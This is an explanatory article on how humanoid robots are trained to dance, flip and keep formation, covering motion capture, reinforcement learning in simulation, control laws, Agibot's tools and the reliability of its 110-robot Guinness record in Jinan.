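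Lei and colleagues repaired the jumps with the formula for free fall. In the t seconds after the top of a jump, a body should fall ½gt², where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. After 0.2 seconds, that is about 20 centimetres. If the reconstruction has the athlete only 5 centimetres lower by then, the software moves the whole body down by another 15. A person still has to check the landings that the software flags as ambiguous.

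The next step is retargeting, which converts the human movement into one that fits the robot's proportions and joint limits. Robots often have shorter legs than people, so a robot that copied a dancer's stride exactly could overstretch and fall. *UniTracker* (Yin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) retargets in two steps. It first reshapes a digital model of the human body until 16 of its parts line up with the matching parts of the robot. Then, for each recording, it searches for the joint angles that keep the robot's parts as close as possible to the human's, while penalising abrupt changes between frames. The robot's hand goes to roughly the same place as the dancer's, though its elbow may bend at a different angle.

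Retargeting gives the robot a series of poses but not the forces needed to move through them. In one stride of Zhang and colleagues' retargeted dance, the swinging leg turned at up to 20 radians per second (about three full turns a second), and the torso could hardly compensate. A human dancer compensates for such a swing without thinking, but the robot needs a controller to do so with motors and different limbs.

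### Practising in a simulator

Most research groups now train the controller by reinforcement learning. The controller is a policy, a program that turns sensor readings into joint commands many times a second. At first its commands are nearly random and the robot falls over. After each batch of attempts, the training software adjusts the policy to make commands that scored well more likely. The robot falls far too many times for this to be done on real hardware, so the training happens in a simulator.

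*What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (Amadio and Mingo Hoffman, 2026) trained its policies on 8,192 simulated copies of the Unitree G1, a humanoid that many laboratories use. Each training run took about 25 hours on a single graphics card and gave the simulated robots roughly two and a half years of practice. Stieler said the robots at the CCTV gala had trained "hundreds or thousands of times", which may be an underestimate if he meant to include simulated attempts.

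The score is called the reward, and it is usually a weighted sum of terms like this one:

reward term = weight × exp(−error² / σ²)

Each term compares one feature of the robot's movement with the reference. A perfect match gives exp(0), which is 1, and the value shrinks towards 0 as the error grows. The constant σ sets how quickly it shrinks. The table shows three of the terms, calculated with the σ values that Amadio and Mingo Hoffman used, for a robot that is slightly off in each one.

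| Feature | Error | σ | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angles | 0.1 radians (about 6°) | 0.3 | exp(−0.01 / 0.09) | 0.89 |
| Positions of body parts | 0.05 metres | 0.3 | exp(−0.0025 / 0.09) | 0.97 |
| Speeds of body parts | 0.5 metres per second | 1.0 | exp(−0.25 / 1) | 0.78 |

All three terms have a weight of 1, so the robot scores about 2.6 out of a possible 3 at that moment. If its joints were off by 0.6 radians (34°) instead, the first value would drop to 0.02.

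When a robot has lost the routine completely, getting a few degrees closer hardly changes its score, so it learns little from carrying on. The software therefore stops an attempt when the robot strays too far. It also starts new attempts at random points in the routine, so the robot can practise the end before it can get through the beginning.

The full reward also includes penalties. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman subtract points for slipping feet, heavy footfalls, jerky commands and joints that get too close to their limits. Yin and colleagues deduct 200 points when an attempt has to stop early, while perfect tracking earns only about six points per step. These rewards don't specify how to balance, but the robot learns to do it because falling lowers its score.

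This differs slightly from the imitation learning that Stieler described. The robot imitates the dancer's poses, but the recording contains no motor commands to copy, so the robot has to learn those by trial and error.

### From the simulator to a real floor

A policy can do well in a simulator by exploiting inaccuracies in the simulated physics. For example, if the simulated floor has more grip than the real one, the robot may learn to push off at an angle that makes it slip on stage. Engineers deal with this by varying the simulated physics, a technique called domain randomisation. The policy receives no input identifying which version of the physics is in use, so it has to learn movements that work in all of them.

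During training, Amadio and Mingo Hoffman varied the friction between foot and floor by a factor of four and shifted the torso's centre of mass by up to 5 centimetres. The simulator also shoved the robot every one to three seconds, changing its speed by up to half a metre per second in each horizontal direction. Lei and colleagues went further for their martial arts moves, making gravity up to 44 per cent stronger than the Earth's.

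After training, the policy stays the same and runs on the real robot, typically 50 times a second. In Amadio and Mingo Hoffman's system, the policy receives the angle and speed of every joint, the direction of gravity, how fast the body is turning, its own previous command, and the reference pose and speed for that moment. It receives no camera images. It also has a memory of the last fifth of a second, without which its errors in the position and tilt of the torso rose by 38 to 50 per cent.

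The policy's output is a small correction to the reference angle of each joint. The corrected angle becomes the joint's target, and a simple control law turns it into a torque, or turning force:

torque = kp × (target angle − actual angle) − kd × joint speed

The first part pulls the joint towards its target like a spring, and the second slows it like a brake. For the G1's knee, Amadio and Mingo Hoffman set kp to 99.1 and kd to 6.31. Suppose the dance calls for a knee angle of 0.5 radians, and the knee is at that angle but still bending at 0.5 radians per second. Without a correction, the torque is 99.1 × 0 − 6.31 × 0.5, or about −3.2 newton metres, so the motor gently slows the knee. If the robot is tipping and the policy adds 0.1 radians to the target, the torque becomes 99.1 × 0.1 − 6.31 × 0.5, or about 6.8 newton metres, so the motor bends the knee further even though the dance still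 calls for 0.5 radians.

Larger values of kp make the joints stiffer. When Amadio and Mingo Hoffman tried a stiffer setting, the robot was not clearly better at following the reference motion. During a crouch on the real G1, the highest torque rose from 54.5 to 75.2 newton metres, and the ankles wobbled more.

The researchers' policy worked on the real robot without further training. They pushed and dragged the robot by hand while it moved, and it kept or regained its balance. It also did squats on a soft mattress, a surface that was not part of its training, although the researchers thought it would need extra training to walk on one.

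### What the robot decides during a routine

A robot that dances this way keeps its own balance, but nearly everything else is scripted. A choreographer has chosen the moves, their order and their speed. In each performance, the robot works out again how far each joint should depart from the recorded angle to stay upright, because the floor, the battery and the motors are never in exactly the same state. A wheeled robot such as the G2 could come much closer to just playing back the recorded joint angles.

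The policy's inputs also determine what the robot can react to. If someone pushes it, its sensors register the tilt and it steps or leans to recover. It cannot see an obstacle or a partner who has stopped, so it responds to a collision as it would to any other push.

Amadio and Mingo Hoffman had the G1 crouch with a 1.5-kilogram box between its hands and then stand up with it, but they were careful to write that this was "not autonomous manipulation". The robot did not sense where the box was and would have made the same movement without it.

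The same kind of policy can drive a teleoperated or more autonomous robot, because it follows a reference from any source. The reference can be a stored file, the live movements of a person wearing motion sensors, or the output of another program that generates movements in real time. The audience sees a robot moving smoothly in all three cases.

*SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the chip company Nvidia that does all of this with one policy. A user can steer the robot with a gamepad, control it through a virtual-reality headset, type "dance like a monkey", or play music for it to dance to. For the gamepad, a separate planning program produces the next 0.8 to 2.4 seconds of movement and can revise its plan every tenth of a second. This lets the robot change direction on command, which Stieler said the robots at the CCTV gala could not do. If he was right,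 the limitation came from how their makers had prepared them for the show, not from motion tracking in general.

Music control is the closest of these to improvisation. A program replaces the choreographer and generates a dance to suit the rhythm and melody, so nobody fixes the steps in advance. But the robot doesn't respond to its audience or other dancers unless somebody adds sensors and software for that.

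### How many movements one policy can learn

Until recently, engineers often trained a separate policy for each routine. In newer systems, a single policy learns thousands of movements. Yin and colleagues' policy could follow more than 8,100, and Amadio and Mingo Hoffman trained theirs on 11,151, including walks, dances, gestures and stretches.

To find out which of the usual design choices matter, Amadio and Mingo Hoffman changed one at a time and tested each version of the policy in simulation on 1,024 movements it had not practised. None of the versions fell, so they were compared on accuracy. Giving the policy only the target position of each joint, without the target speed, increased the errors by 7 to 15 per cent. A popular but more complicated method, in which a "teacher" policy with perfect information about the simulation guides a "student" without it, brought only small gains. Yin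 and colleagues use a version of this method, so the extra effort may be worthwhile in some designs and not in others.

The standard policy kept the robot's limbs within about 4 centimetres of their correct positions relative to its body, but the body was on average 20 centimetres from where it should have been. The policy's inputs don't include the robot's position on the floor, so the robot can perform every step correctly and still drift out of place. That drift would matter much more in a formation of 24 than in a solo.

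Luo and colleagues tested whether more data and computing power would make a better policy. They used about 700 hours of motion capture, which included dance, sword fighting and martial arts. They also enlarged the policy from 1.2 million to 42 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. The largest version trained for a week on 128 processors. It failed 0.4 per cent of the time on kinds of movement absent from its training, compared with 2.0 per cent for the smallest version.

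The results carried over well to a real G1, which completed 123 of 124 movements with one attempt at each. Its feet were the least accurate, with an average error of 5.4 centimetres, compared with 2.9 in simulation. The standard for success was fairly lenient. The robot's torso, hands and feet only had to stay within 25 centimetres of their reference heights, so a robot that drifted across the floor could still pass.

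A company preparing a gala may not need anything on this scale. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman used less than 1/800 as many processor-hours and had no falls in their own simulated tests, though their test movements were different and probably easier. A large general policy is most useful when the robot's movements aren't known in advance, but engineers preparing a show know every step weeks ahead and can train on exactly those steps.

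### Flips, kicks and falls

Acrobatics are still difficult for general controllers. Lei and colleagues chose seven hard movements from their martial arts videos, including a backflip, a flip supported by the hands, a running strike and five minutes of tai chi. They tested three general controllers in simulation, with six attempts at each movement. SONIC succeeded in most of its attempts at the tai chi, the running strike and standing on one leg, but failed every attempt at the other four movements. The other two controllers failed every attempt at all seven. Luo and colleagues' figure of 99.6 per cent therefore applies to more ordinary movements.

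Lei and colleagues' method succeeded in all six attempts at each of the seven movements. The comparison was uneven, because their policies seem to have trained on these movements, while the other controllers had not. But it illustrates what specialised training can add.

Much of the improvement came from training in stages. A video shows where an athlete's body goes in a backflip, but not how hard the legs push, and a robot's legs need to push differently from a person's. If the training software requires an exact copy from the start, the robot fails every attempt within moments and never learns a push that works. Lei and colleagues began with loose tolerances and tightened them later. On a full sideways flip, training with strict tolerances throughout stalled at a reward of 7.8, while staged training reached 54.6.

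Lei and colleagues also started more attempts from the calmer moments of a movement, which in a flip come before take-off and after landing. They calculated an energy for each frame from the speeds of the joints and body parts, and made low-energy frames more likely starting points. A common alternative is to restart the robot where it makes the largest errors, but in a flip that is usually in mid-air, where it can do little to correct its movement.

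The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence combined specialised and general training, according to Beijing Daily's *Capable of Thomas Flares and Dozens of 'Dynamic Movements'* (2026). It first trained expert policies for different movements, then used reinforcement learning that took the limits of real motors into account. The resulting system, OmniXtreme, performs backflips, martial arts kicks and Thomas flares (a gymnast's leg-swinging move) with a success rate of over 90 per cent. That is impressive for a single system, but the organisers of a live show would want a much higher rate for each flip.

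A policy trained only on a routine does not learn how to get up after a fall. Lei and colleagues therefore started some of the training attempts with the robot on the floor. To produce realistic fallen poses, they switched off the simulated motors and let the robot collapse. They gave an extra reward for getting up whenever the robot's shoulders were much lower or higher than the reference required. The same policy learned to dance, resist pushes, stand up again and rejoin the routine, without any recordings of people getting up.

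In successful attempts, the robot was upright an average of 0.7 seconds after it started to recover. The fastest earlier method in the comparison took about 1.6 seconds and the slowest nearly 7. The real G1 also got up from its front, back and side and from twisted positions. Laboratory robots could already get up by themselves when Brooks complained that companies' humanoids could not, and the problem now looks much closer to being solved. Lei and colleagues add that the fastest recovery isn't always the best, since a robot that springs up violently wears out its motors and may hit someone.

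### Planning the forces instead of learning them

Robots can also be made to dance without reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues used a model-based controller, which calculates the forces from equations for how the robot's body moves. Their robot, the Kuavo 4Pro, is a full-size humanoid that stands 1.66 metres tall and weighs 55 kilograms.

Before the show, an optimisation program went through the retargeted dance in short overlapping windows. It changed the movement wherever a motor would have exceeded its limits or a foot would have slipped. In one stride, it slowed the swinging leg and the arms to keep the torso upright. A whole dance took about 11 minutes to process on a desktop computer.

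During the dance, a second program repeated a similar calculation about 50 times a second, starting from the robot's actual position. It predicted the next 1.2 seconds and could move the next footstep to prevent a fall. When the researchers shortened the prediction to 0.6 seconds, it no longer covered a whole step. The robot then tried to correct itself mainly by bending its knee, reached the joint's limit and lost its balance. Predicting further ahead takes more computing time, and each calculation for 1.2 seconds already took about 21 milliseconds, slightly more than the 20 milliseconds available when running 50 calculations a second.

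Four of these robots danced for four minutes at the opening of the 2025 Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing. They stood 3 metres apart without safety barriers. Their feet sank into the soft carpet, which changed the height at which each step landed, but none of them failed.

With this approach, a new dance takes minutes of computing instead of a day of training, and engineers can see which limit caused a problem. But people still had to label when each foot touched the ground and shorten some strides by hand. The researchers also expected difficulties with faster movements, while policies trained by reinforcement learning already do flips. Both methods leave the robot with about the same freedom. It follows fixed choreography, but it controls the forces it applies and can adjust where it puts its feet.

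### Agibot's own tools

AgiBot (2025) introduced LinkCraft on 24 October 2025, about three and a half months before the gala, as a platform for making robot performances without programming. A user films a dance or a martial arts move on a phone and uploads the video. LinkCraft extracts the movement, retargets it and turns it into a control program through what the company calls "cloud-based imitation learning". The research papers describe the same steps, but AgiBot published no error rates or training details. LinkCraft was first available for the X2, the model that later opened Agibot Night.

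Users can then arrange movements, sounds and facial expressions on a timeline, much as they would edit a video. The platform came with more than 180 ready-made sets of actions and 140 expression templates. It can also send different parts to several robots at once, as a group dance requires.

At a trade fair in Shanghai that November, visitors could film a short gesture, such as a wave or a heart sign, and have an X2 copy it. According to AgiBot, one visitor taught the robot a new gesture "within minutes". That is too fast for a training run like Amadio and Mingo Hoffman's, which took 25 hours. LinkCraft probably uses a general policy that is already trained and needs only a new reference from each video. A wave is also much easier than a kick, because the robot can keep both feet on the floor.

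A later account supports this guess. In August 2026, Agibot's robots won 46 medals at the World Humanoid Robot Games, where an Expedition A3 performed tai chi and ballroom dancing. *智元首次出征机器人运动会46枚奖牌实力登顶* (2026), an article on the account of Shanghai's economy and information technology commission (上海经信委), says the A3 relied on a pre-trained motion model, which had learned general patterns of movement from LinkCraft's large collection of motion data. It also says the robot's skills came from simulation. This is the closest thing to a public explanation of how Agibot's robots learn to dance, but it is about a different event and a newer robot.

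According to the same article, Agibot equipped the X2 for the obstacle races with vision and a separate control system that could make some decisions about the terrain by itself, while most other systems relied only on sensing their own joints. Joint sensing alone is enough for a dance on a flat stage but not for a course with irregular obstacles.

Agibot presented two models for movement at its partner conference in April 2026. According to AGIBOT (2026), the first, BFM (Behavioral Foundation Model), can imitate a person from a single demonstration or short video. The second, GCFM (Generative Control Foundation Model), turns text, sound or video into movement in real time and allows "dynamic improvisation". Judging by these descriptions, BFM resembles a general motion-tracking policy and GCFM resembles the programs that supply SONIC with new movements. Agibot gave no success rates for either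 model, so they are hard to compare with the published systems.

Ten weeks after Agibot Night, Agibot announced the model that it associates with improvisation. This timing casts some doubt on Gasgoo's claim about improvisation at the gala. An early version of the model may have existed in February, but Agibot would have had good reason to mention it if the show had used it.

### Speech, songs and comic timing

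A robot's voice can be scripted, like its dancing. In LinkCraft, the user uploads a recording, makes a new one or has the software synthesise a voice with a chosen tone and emotion. The software then analyses the words and generates matching gestures and facial expressions. The same approach would work for lip-syncing a ballad, though Elf Xuan's maker, AheadForm, may use different software.

In the comedy sketches, the robots' lines could have played at fixed times, with the human actors adjusting to them. Or someone backstage could have started each line on cue, which would allow for a late actor or a long laugh. Agibot has not said which method it used.

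A robot can also hold a real conversation, as Agibot showed at a film music gala in Macau in September 2026. 浦东观察's *智元灵犀X2、远征A3亮相大湾区电影音乐晚会* (2026) reports that an A3 chatted with presenters and stars in the livestream studio, where they could interrupt it at any time, and that several X2s danced behind two singers. The A3 had to come up with its answers on the spot, while the X2s only had to perform steps they had already learned. The article is promotional, so its claim that the conversation ran without hitches may be exaggerated.

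The A3 used WITA Omni, a model that produces speech, gestures and facial expressions together from what the robot sees and hears. Agibot presented it in April, and at the end of October 紫牛新闻 reported that it would reach all of China in December 2026. The robots in February's sketches therefore probably didn't use it in its present form. Agibot's receptionist robots could already answer visitors' questions by then, but a sketch writer is unlikely to have wanted the robots to improvise their lines.

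### How Agibot probably made the gala's routines

Agibot does not seem to have disclosed how it made any of the routines. In its release on the day of the show, the company credited "advanced locomotion control" for the smooth group dances but did not mention motion capture, LinkCraft, simulation or training. The explanation below is inferred from the company's other statements and from common practice.

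The opening dance by 24 X2s was almost certainly a fixed routine with live balance corrections. The X2 could already use LinkCraft, every robot had to make the same movements at the same time, and Xinhua called the whole production "meticulously staged". The source of the movements is less clear. Agibot had the resources to hire dancers and a motion-capture studio, which would have given cleaner recordings than a phone. But there are signs that it also worked from video. A month earlier, at the CES trade fair in Las Vegas, it had shown what the report *AGIBOT X2 30-DoF dance robot + video-to-BVH motion training pipeline* describes as a way to train the X2 from video. BVH is a common file format for skeleton movements.

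The flips and kicks probably needed their own extra training, since general controllers did so badly on Lei and colleagues' acrobatics. The X2 on the wire hardly had to balance.

The waltz is the hardest of the dances to judge. If it was scripted, Agibot could have stored a path for the G2's base and a series of arm positions. Even then, the robot could have reacted somewhat to its human partner, because force control could have let its arms give way a little when the partner pulled.

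## Keeping many robots in step without a fall

A waltzing G2 has to coordinate with one partner, but in a group routine each robot has to make the same move at the same moment as all the others, and from the right spot on the floor. The policy that keeps a robot upright doesn't help with timing or positioning, so group control has to give the robots a shared clock and a way to track their positions.

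### Shared time

Suppose two robots swing an arm through the same arc, but one robot's clock is 20 milliseconds behind. AGIBOT's *Expedition A3 Overview*, a manual for developers, lists a hand speed of 3 metres per second for the Expedition A3 when the hand carries nothing. At that speed the late hand trails by 6 centimetres, which is enough to make a row of arms look ragged. In a slow gesture at half a metre per second, the gap is only 1 centimetre and hardly anyone would notice. A policy that runs 50 times a second sends a command every 20 milliseconds, so a robot that starts one command late is 20 milliseconds behind.

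Loading the routine onto every robot in advance, along with a start time, is safer than sending them all a "go" signal. Wireless messages take varying amounts of time to arrive, especially on a busy network, so robots waiting for a signal could start at different moments. If each robot starts when its own clock reaches the set time, network delays matter much less, as long as the clocks agree.

A robot can set its clock by requesting the time from a central computer. If the answer arrives 10 milliseconds after the request, the robot assumes the return trip took half of that time and adds 5 milliseconds to the time it received. If the return trip took 8 milliseconds, the robot's clock will be 3 milliseconds slow, and its hand will trail by at most about a centimetre.

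Clocks also drift. An ordinary quartz clock may gain or lose about 20 millionths of a second each second. Two clocks drifting in opposite directions at that rate would be 20 milliseconds apart after a little over eight minutes and 144 milliseconds apart after an hour. Setting the clocks once would be enough for a single dance but not for a whole gala.

Robots could instead listen for the beat, as human dancers do, but a robot 7 metres further from the loudspeaker than another would hear each beat about 20 milliseconds later.

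A3s share a single time base and stay synchronised to the millisecond, according to 浦东观察's *110台人形机器人同台起舞，智元远征A3创吉尼斯世界纪录* (2026), which relays Agibot's account. At that precision, a fast-moving hand would be only about 3 millimetres out of line. The claim is plausible, but Agibot does not seem to have published any measurements.

### Shared position

Robots with matched clocks can still wander out of formation. If a robot makes every step 1 centimetre too long, it will be a metre too far forward after 100 steps. If each step is randomly 1 centimetre too long or too short, the errors partly cancel out, and the robot will typically be about 10 centimetres off. Errors in direction are worse. A robot that sets off 10 degrees from its intended course and walks 3 metres ends up about half a metre to one side. That is roughly the width of an A3, which measures 52 centimetres, so in a tight formation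 the robot could be standing in its neighbour's place.

Its joint sensors can't fully correct this because they don't detect how far a foot has slid. The robot needs a position measured from outside its body, which ultra-wideband (UWB) radio provides.

UWB measures distance by timing very short radio pulses. Engineers put radios called anchors at known points around the hall, and each robot carries a radio of its own. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second). In one common version, the robot sends a pulse and the anchor replies after a fixed wait:

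distance = speed of light × (total time − anchor's wait) / 2

Suppose the anchor waits 300,000 nanoseconds before replying, and the robot receives the reply 300,080 nanoseconds after sending its pulse. The signals spent 80 nanoseconds in the air, 40 in each direction, so the anchor is 12 metres away. The robot is therefore somewhere on a circle around the anchor. A second anchor gives another circle, which usually crosses the first at two points, and a third anchor shows which point is correct.

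The timing has to be extremely accurate. If the anchor's clock ran slow by 10 parts in a million, its wait would be 3 nanoseconds too long and the distance would be wrong by 45 centimetres. Many systems therefore exchange an extra message to cancel the difference between the two clocks. In another version, the anchors transmit and the robots only listen, comparing when the pulses arrive. That suits large groups because the robots don't have to take turns transmitting. Agibot has not said which version it uses.

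The pulses are short so that the receiver can tell the direct signal from echoes off the walls and floor. But in a crowd, other robots often block the direct path. The receiver may then time an echo instead, and if the echo travelled a metre further, the robot will seem a metre further from that anchor than it is.

Agibot calls its method "fusion positioning", which normally means combining UWB with other sensors that can catch such errors. 浦东观察 reports that the A3s held their positions in sunlight and when robots and passers-by blocked the signal. Sunlight doesn't disturb UWB's radio pulses, so the mention of it may mean that the method also uses the A3's cameras.

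Agibot's product page for the A3 describes the positioning system as "centimeter-level" but lists a single robot's accuracy as within 10 centimetres. The developer manual also gives 10 centimetres, plus 10 degrees for direction. Most readers would take "centimeter-level" to mean an error of 1 or 2 centimetres. Both descriptions could be right if Agibot is using the phrase loosely, or if a robot that stands still gets a better result by averaging many readings. The 10-centimetre figure is safer to rely on because it appears in the technical specifications.

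An accuracy of 10 centimetres is enough for most formations. Two neighbouring robots could each be 10 centimetres off and end up 20 centimetres closer than planned, so the choreographer has to leave at least that much extra space. The main benefit of UWB is that errors don't add up over time, so a robot that is within 10 centimetres of its mark in the first minute can still be within 10 centimetres in the tenth.

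### LinkBots

Agibot's group control system for the A3 is called LinkBots. Le Fil Robotique's *AgiBot synchronise 110 humanoïdes Expedition A3 pour un record Guinness* (2026) cites Agibot senior vice-president Wang Chuang as saying that LinkBots calculates the paths for formation changes from each robot's actual state instead of replaying recorded movements. If a robot has drifted to the left, for example, its next path starts from its actual position. LinkBots can also send different instructions to different subgroups. Its autonomy is narrow because the choreographer still decides where every robot should end up.

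The system also has to cope with breakdowns. 闪电新闻's *上百台人形机器人同时跳舞，刷新吉尼斯世界纪录！* (2026), from a news service in Shandong province, says that two 5G modules make the A3's connection more reliable, and that the formation carries on undisturbed if one robot drops out. This is sensible, because if every robot had to wait for confirmation from all the others, the system would stop whenever one of them lost its signal.

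Agibot has not said whether it used LinkBots at Agibot Night. By then it had a simpler tool, LinkCraft, which offered synchronised control of several robots, according to Gizmochina (2025). If the robots mostly stayed in place, the opening dance by 24 X2s may have needed little more than a shared start time and marks on the floor.

### The record in Jinan

The best-documented test of LinkBots took place on 24 October 2026 at an exhibition centre in Jinan, Shandong, where 110 A3s danced together for 5 minutes and 43 seconds. They walked to new positions, jumped, changed formation, made a wave and formed the numbers of a countdown. A Guinness World Records adjudicator watched in person and confirmed the final count, according to IT之家's *智元在山东济南组织110台人形机器人同时跳舞，创下吉尼斯世界纪录* (2026). That count is much more reliable than any figure for Agibot Night.

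Guinness does not seem to have published the rules for this record. Business Insider's *1,007 synchronized dancing robots just broke a world record* reported that the robots in an earlier record, in 2016, had to dance in unison for a minute. If the same minimum applied in Jinan, the A3s danced for more than five times as long as they needed to. Le Fil Robotique wrote that the main criterion was for the whole fleet to finish without a single error. That may have been Agibot's own goal rather than a Guinness rule, because in 2017 Guinness simply deducted the robots that fell.

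Agibot also said the robots danced with millisecond timing and centimetre-level positioning. The adjudicator's count doesn't confirm either claim, and nobody seems to have published independent measurements. IT之家 also reported "zero errors" but didn't explain what would have counted as an error.

Xinhua's *110 humanoid robots set dance world record* (2026) says the robots danced with "no real-time human control". 紫牛新闻 wrote that one person with one computer directed them all. Both can be true if that person started the routine and then watched the screen. The small number of operators isn't very informative, since according to FIRSTonline, a single smartphone controlled 1,372 dancing robots in Rome in 2018.

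Wang said that all the A3s were ordinary production models, with no special tuning. He credited the production line, which gives every robot the same movement library, torque settings and joint zero positions. A joint's zero position is the angle from which it measures its movements. If the shoulder's zero position were off by 2 degrees, the hand at the end of a 70-centimetre arm would be about 2.4 centimetres out of place, however accurate the clocks were. If Wang's account is right, a hundred well-matched robots are decent evidence of consistent manufacturing.

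The A3s also got out of their transport boxes and took their starting positions by themselves, according to 浦东观察. People presumably brought the boxes close to the dance floor first.

### Fewer robots, but bigger ones

The record in Jinan was for humanoids only, while the older Guinness title, set in Rome with more than twelve times as many robots, is for robots of any kind. Guinness does not seem to have published its definition of a humanoid, though size is probably part of it.

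| Record | Robots at the start | Robots counted | Share lost | Height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qingdao, 2016 | 1,040 | 1,007 | 3.2% | – |
| Guangzhou, 2017 | 1,100 | 1,069 | 2.8% | Knee-high |
| Rome, 2018 | – | 1,372 | – | Just under 40 cm |
| Jinan, 2026 | – | 110 | – | 173 cm |

The tasks also differed. In Rome, every robot did the same steps. In Guangzhou, the organisers arranged the robots in a courtyard before they began, according to IBTimes UK's *Watch 1,069 dancing robots set a new Guinness World Record*. Robots that stay roughly where they are placed need a shared start time but barely need to track their positions. The A3s had to move around one another, and each weighs about 55 kilograms, so a collision could have done real damage.

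The older records are useful because they include failures. In Guangzhou, a few robots failed to dance, and others fell over and continued the routine on their backs. About 3 per cent of the robots were excluded from the count in both 2016 and 2017. No separate starting figure has appeared for Jinan, so it isn't certain that exactly 110 robots began the dance.

### Does a larger group show greater reliability?

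Probability gives some support to Qiu Heng's view of the gala as a test of reliability, because every extra robot is one more that could fail. If each of N robots fails with probability p, independently of the others, the formula is:

chance of a clean routine = (1 − p)^N

The table shows the result for the 24 X2s in the opening dance, the 110 A3s in Jinan, and an imaginary routine by 200 robots at once.

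| Chance that one robot fails | 24 robots | 110 robots | 200 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 48% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 79% | 33% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 82% |
| 0.05% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

If each robot has a 1 per cent chance of failing during a routine, 24 robots will usually finish without a failure, but about seven in eight shows with 200 robots will include at least one. To have a 90 per cent chance of a clean routine with 200 robots, a company needs a failure rate of about 0.05 per cent, or one failure in roughly 1,900 performances by a single robot.

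If the A3s had been as unreliable as the small robots of 2016 and 2017, they would have had about a 4 per cent chance of finishing without an error. So if the reports of zero errors are right, the A3s were probably more reliable than those robots, even though they danced for longer and did harder moves.

If each robot had a 2.7 per cent chance of failing, 110 robots would complete a routine cleanly about once in twenty attempts. A single clean routine in Jinan is therefore reasonable evidence that the true rate was below 2.7 per cent, but it can't show that the rate was close to 0.05 per cent. The corresponding limit for 24 robots was 12 per cent, so a clean routine by the larger group is stronger evidence of reliability.

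It isn't clear what N should be for Agibot Night as a whole, because the number of robots that performed is uncertain and any robot that danced in three acts had three chances to fail.

### When the calculation misleads

The formula assumes that robots fail independently, but robots on the same stage share a floor, a radio network and their software, and one that falls may knock over its neighbours. If the floor were slippery on one night in ten, and each robot had a 10 per cent chance of falling on those nights and no chance on others, the average failure rate would still be 1 per cent. But 110 robots would get through without a fall on about 90 per cent of nights instead of 33 per cent, and a clean show would mostly be evidence that the floor was dry. Making the robots as alike as possible, as Wang says Agibot does, improves their timing but also makes them more likely to share a fault.

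Failure rates also depend on the movement. A hundred robots waving with both feet on the floor are a much weaker test than ten robots doing backflips. Global Times wrote that the A3s in Jinan performed flips, but 浦东观察's Chinese report used 翻转, which can also mean turning over or around. The usual word for a somersault is 空翻. Neither outlet reported how many robots made the move at once. If only a few of them did somersaults, the figure of 110 is weak evidence of how reliable the somersaults were.

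Organisers can make a visible fall less likely without improving the robots. They can test 120 in the morning and use the 110 that did best, or replace a faulty robot between two acts. In a filmed show, the director can also cut to a close-up when a robot at the back falls over. That could have hidden a fall from viewers of Agibot Night, but not from an adjudicator in the hall in Jinan. LinkBots' ability to carry on without a missing robot also makes failures harder for an audience to spot.

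Sources also disagree about the conditions in Jinan. 浦东观察 presented the dance as a step from simple indoor settings to open spaces with sunlight and moving crowds, and said the same abilities would work in theme parks and public squares. RFID世界网's *智元110台机器人齐舞破纪录* (2026) called the venue ideal and said success there did not show the robots could cope outdoors or on a production line. Le Fil Robotique also called the venue a controlled environment, and thought the UWB equipment had probably been installed in the hall beforehand. The view that conditions were controlled is more convincing, because the dance took place at an exhibition centre on a date Agibot could prepare for.

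Each event is one sample, and companies have little reason to publicise failed attempts. If each robot has a 1 per cent chance of failing, 110 robots have a one-in-three chance of a clean run, but a company that made three attempts would have about a 70 per cent chance of at least one clean run. Neither Agibot nor the reporters in Jinan said how many rehearsals there were or how many robots fell in them. Ten clean nights in a row with 110 robots, with no attempts left out, would reduce the upper limit on the failure rate from 2.7 per cent to about 0.3 per cent, as long as the nights were different enough for a shared fault to show up.

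## The Expedition A3 and its kung fu video

Agibot released the Expedition A3 on 13 February 2026, five days after Agibot Night, with a video of it doing kung fu. The A3s that danced in Jinan are a newer model than any robot the company named in its account of the gala.

### Three events in one week

Agibot's release about the gala describes what the A2, X2, G2 and D1 did but doesn't mention the A3. heise online also counted four types of Agibot robot, though its list may come from the release. GMT8 Press' *Zhiyuan Robot officially announces the release of the new generation full-size humanoid* (2026) called the video the A3's first appearance. Agibot's list left out Elf Xuan, so it was incomplete and doesn't fully rule out an unannounced A3 at the gala. But no report seems to mention one, and Agibot would have spoiled its own launch by showing the robot early.

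Agibot had already shared another kung fu clip on 7 February, the day before the gala, according to Mugglehead's *Viral clip shows AgiBot humanoids practicing kung fu form with Shaolin monks* (2026). The clip shows X2s punching and kicking in time with monks at the Shaolin Temple in Henan province. The two models are easy to tell apart by height, as the X2 is 131 centimetres tall and the A3 is 173.

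The X2 had done kung fu before. *China's humanoid robot shows off Kung Fu skills* (Ngo, 2025) described company footage from May 2025 in which an X2 broke boards and got up unaided from lying face down. Brooks's complaint about humanoids that can't get up came seven months later.

Abdullahi (2026), in *Chinese Humanoid Robots Perform Kung Fu, Stir Awe and Anxiety Online*, wrote that the robots at the temple appeared to follow the monks' posture and timing like human students. As with the waltz, the humans may instead have been matching the robots' timing. Mugglehead credited an AI system called Genie Operator-1, which it said lets the X2 watch a person and repeat the movement. That is doubtful, because AGIBOT lists the system's successor, GO-2, as a model for handling objects and has separate models for movement.

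Humanoid.Guide, a site that catalogues humanoid robots, was more cautious in *AgiBot humanoids train with Shaolin monks in martial arts demo*. It considered martial arts a compact way to show precise timing and posture, but wanted details of the robots' motors, sensors and training before judging whether they were ready for commercial use.

### Half a second in the air

The A3's video, themed "Peerless Master", is set in a practice room with Chinese New Year decorations. GMT8 Press lists flying kicks, continuous flying kicks, "air strolls" and spinning kicks on the ground. Militarnyi's *Humanoid Robot Expedition A3 AGIBOT Trained to Perform Kung Fu Techniques* adds that the robot hits several objects in succession while airborne.

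The time available for these kicks depends only on how high the robot's centre of mass rises:

time in the air = 2 × √(2 × rise / g)

A jump that rises 0.3 metres lasts 2 × √(0.6 / 9.81), or about 0.49 seconds, taking g as 9.81 m/s². A robot that kicks three times during the jump has about 0.16 seconds for each kick. If its policy runs 50 times a second, it sends only about 25 commands between take-off and landing.

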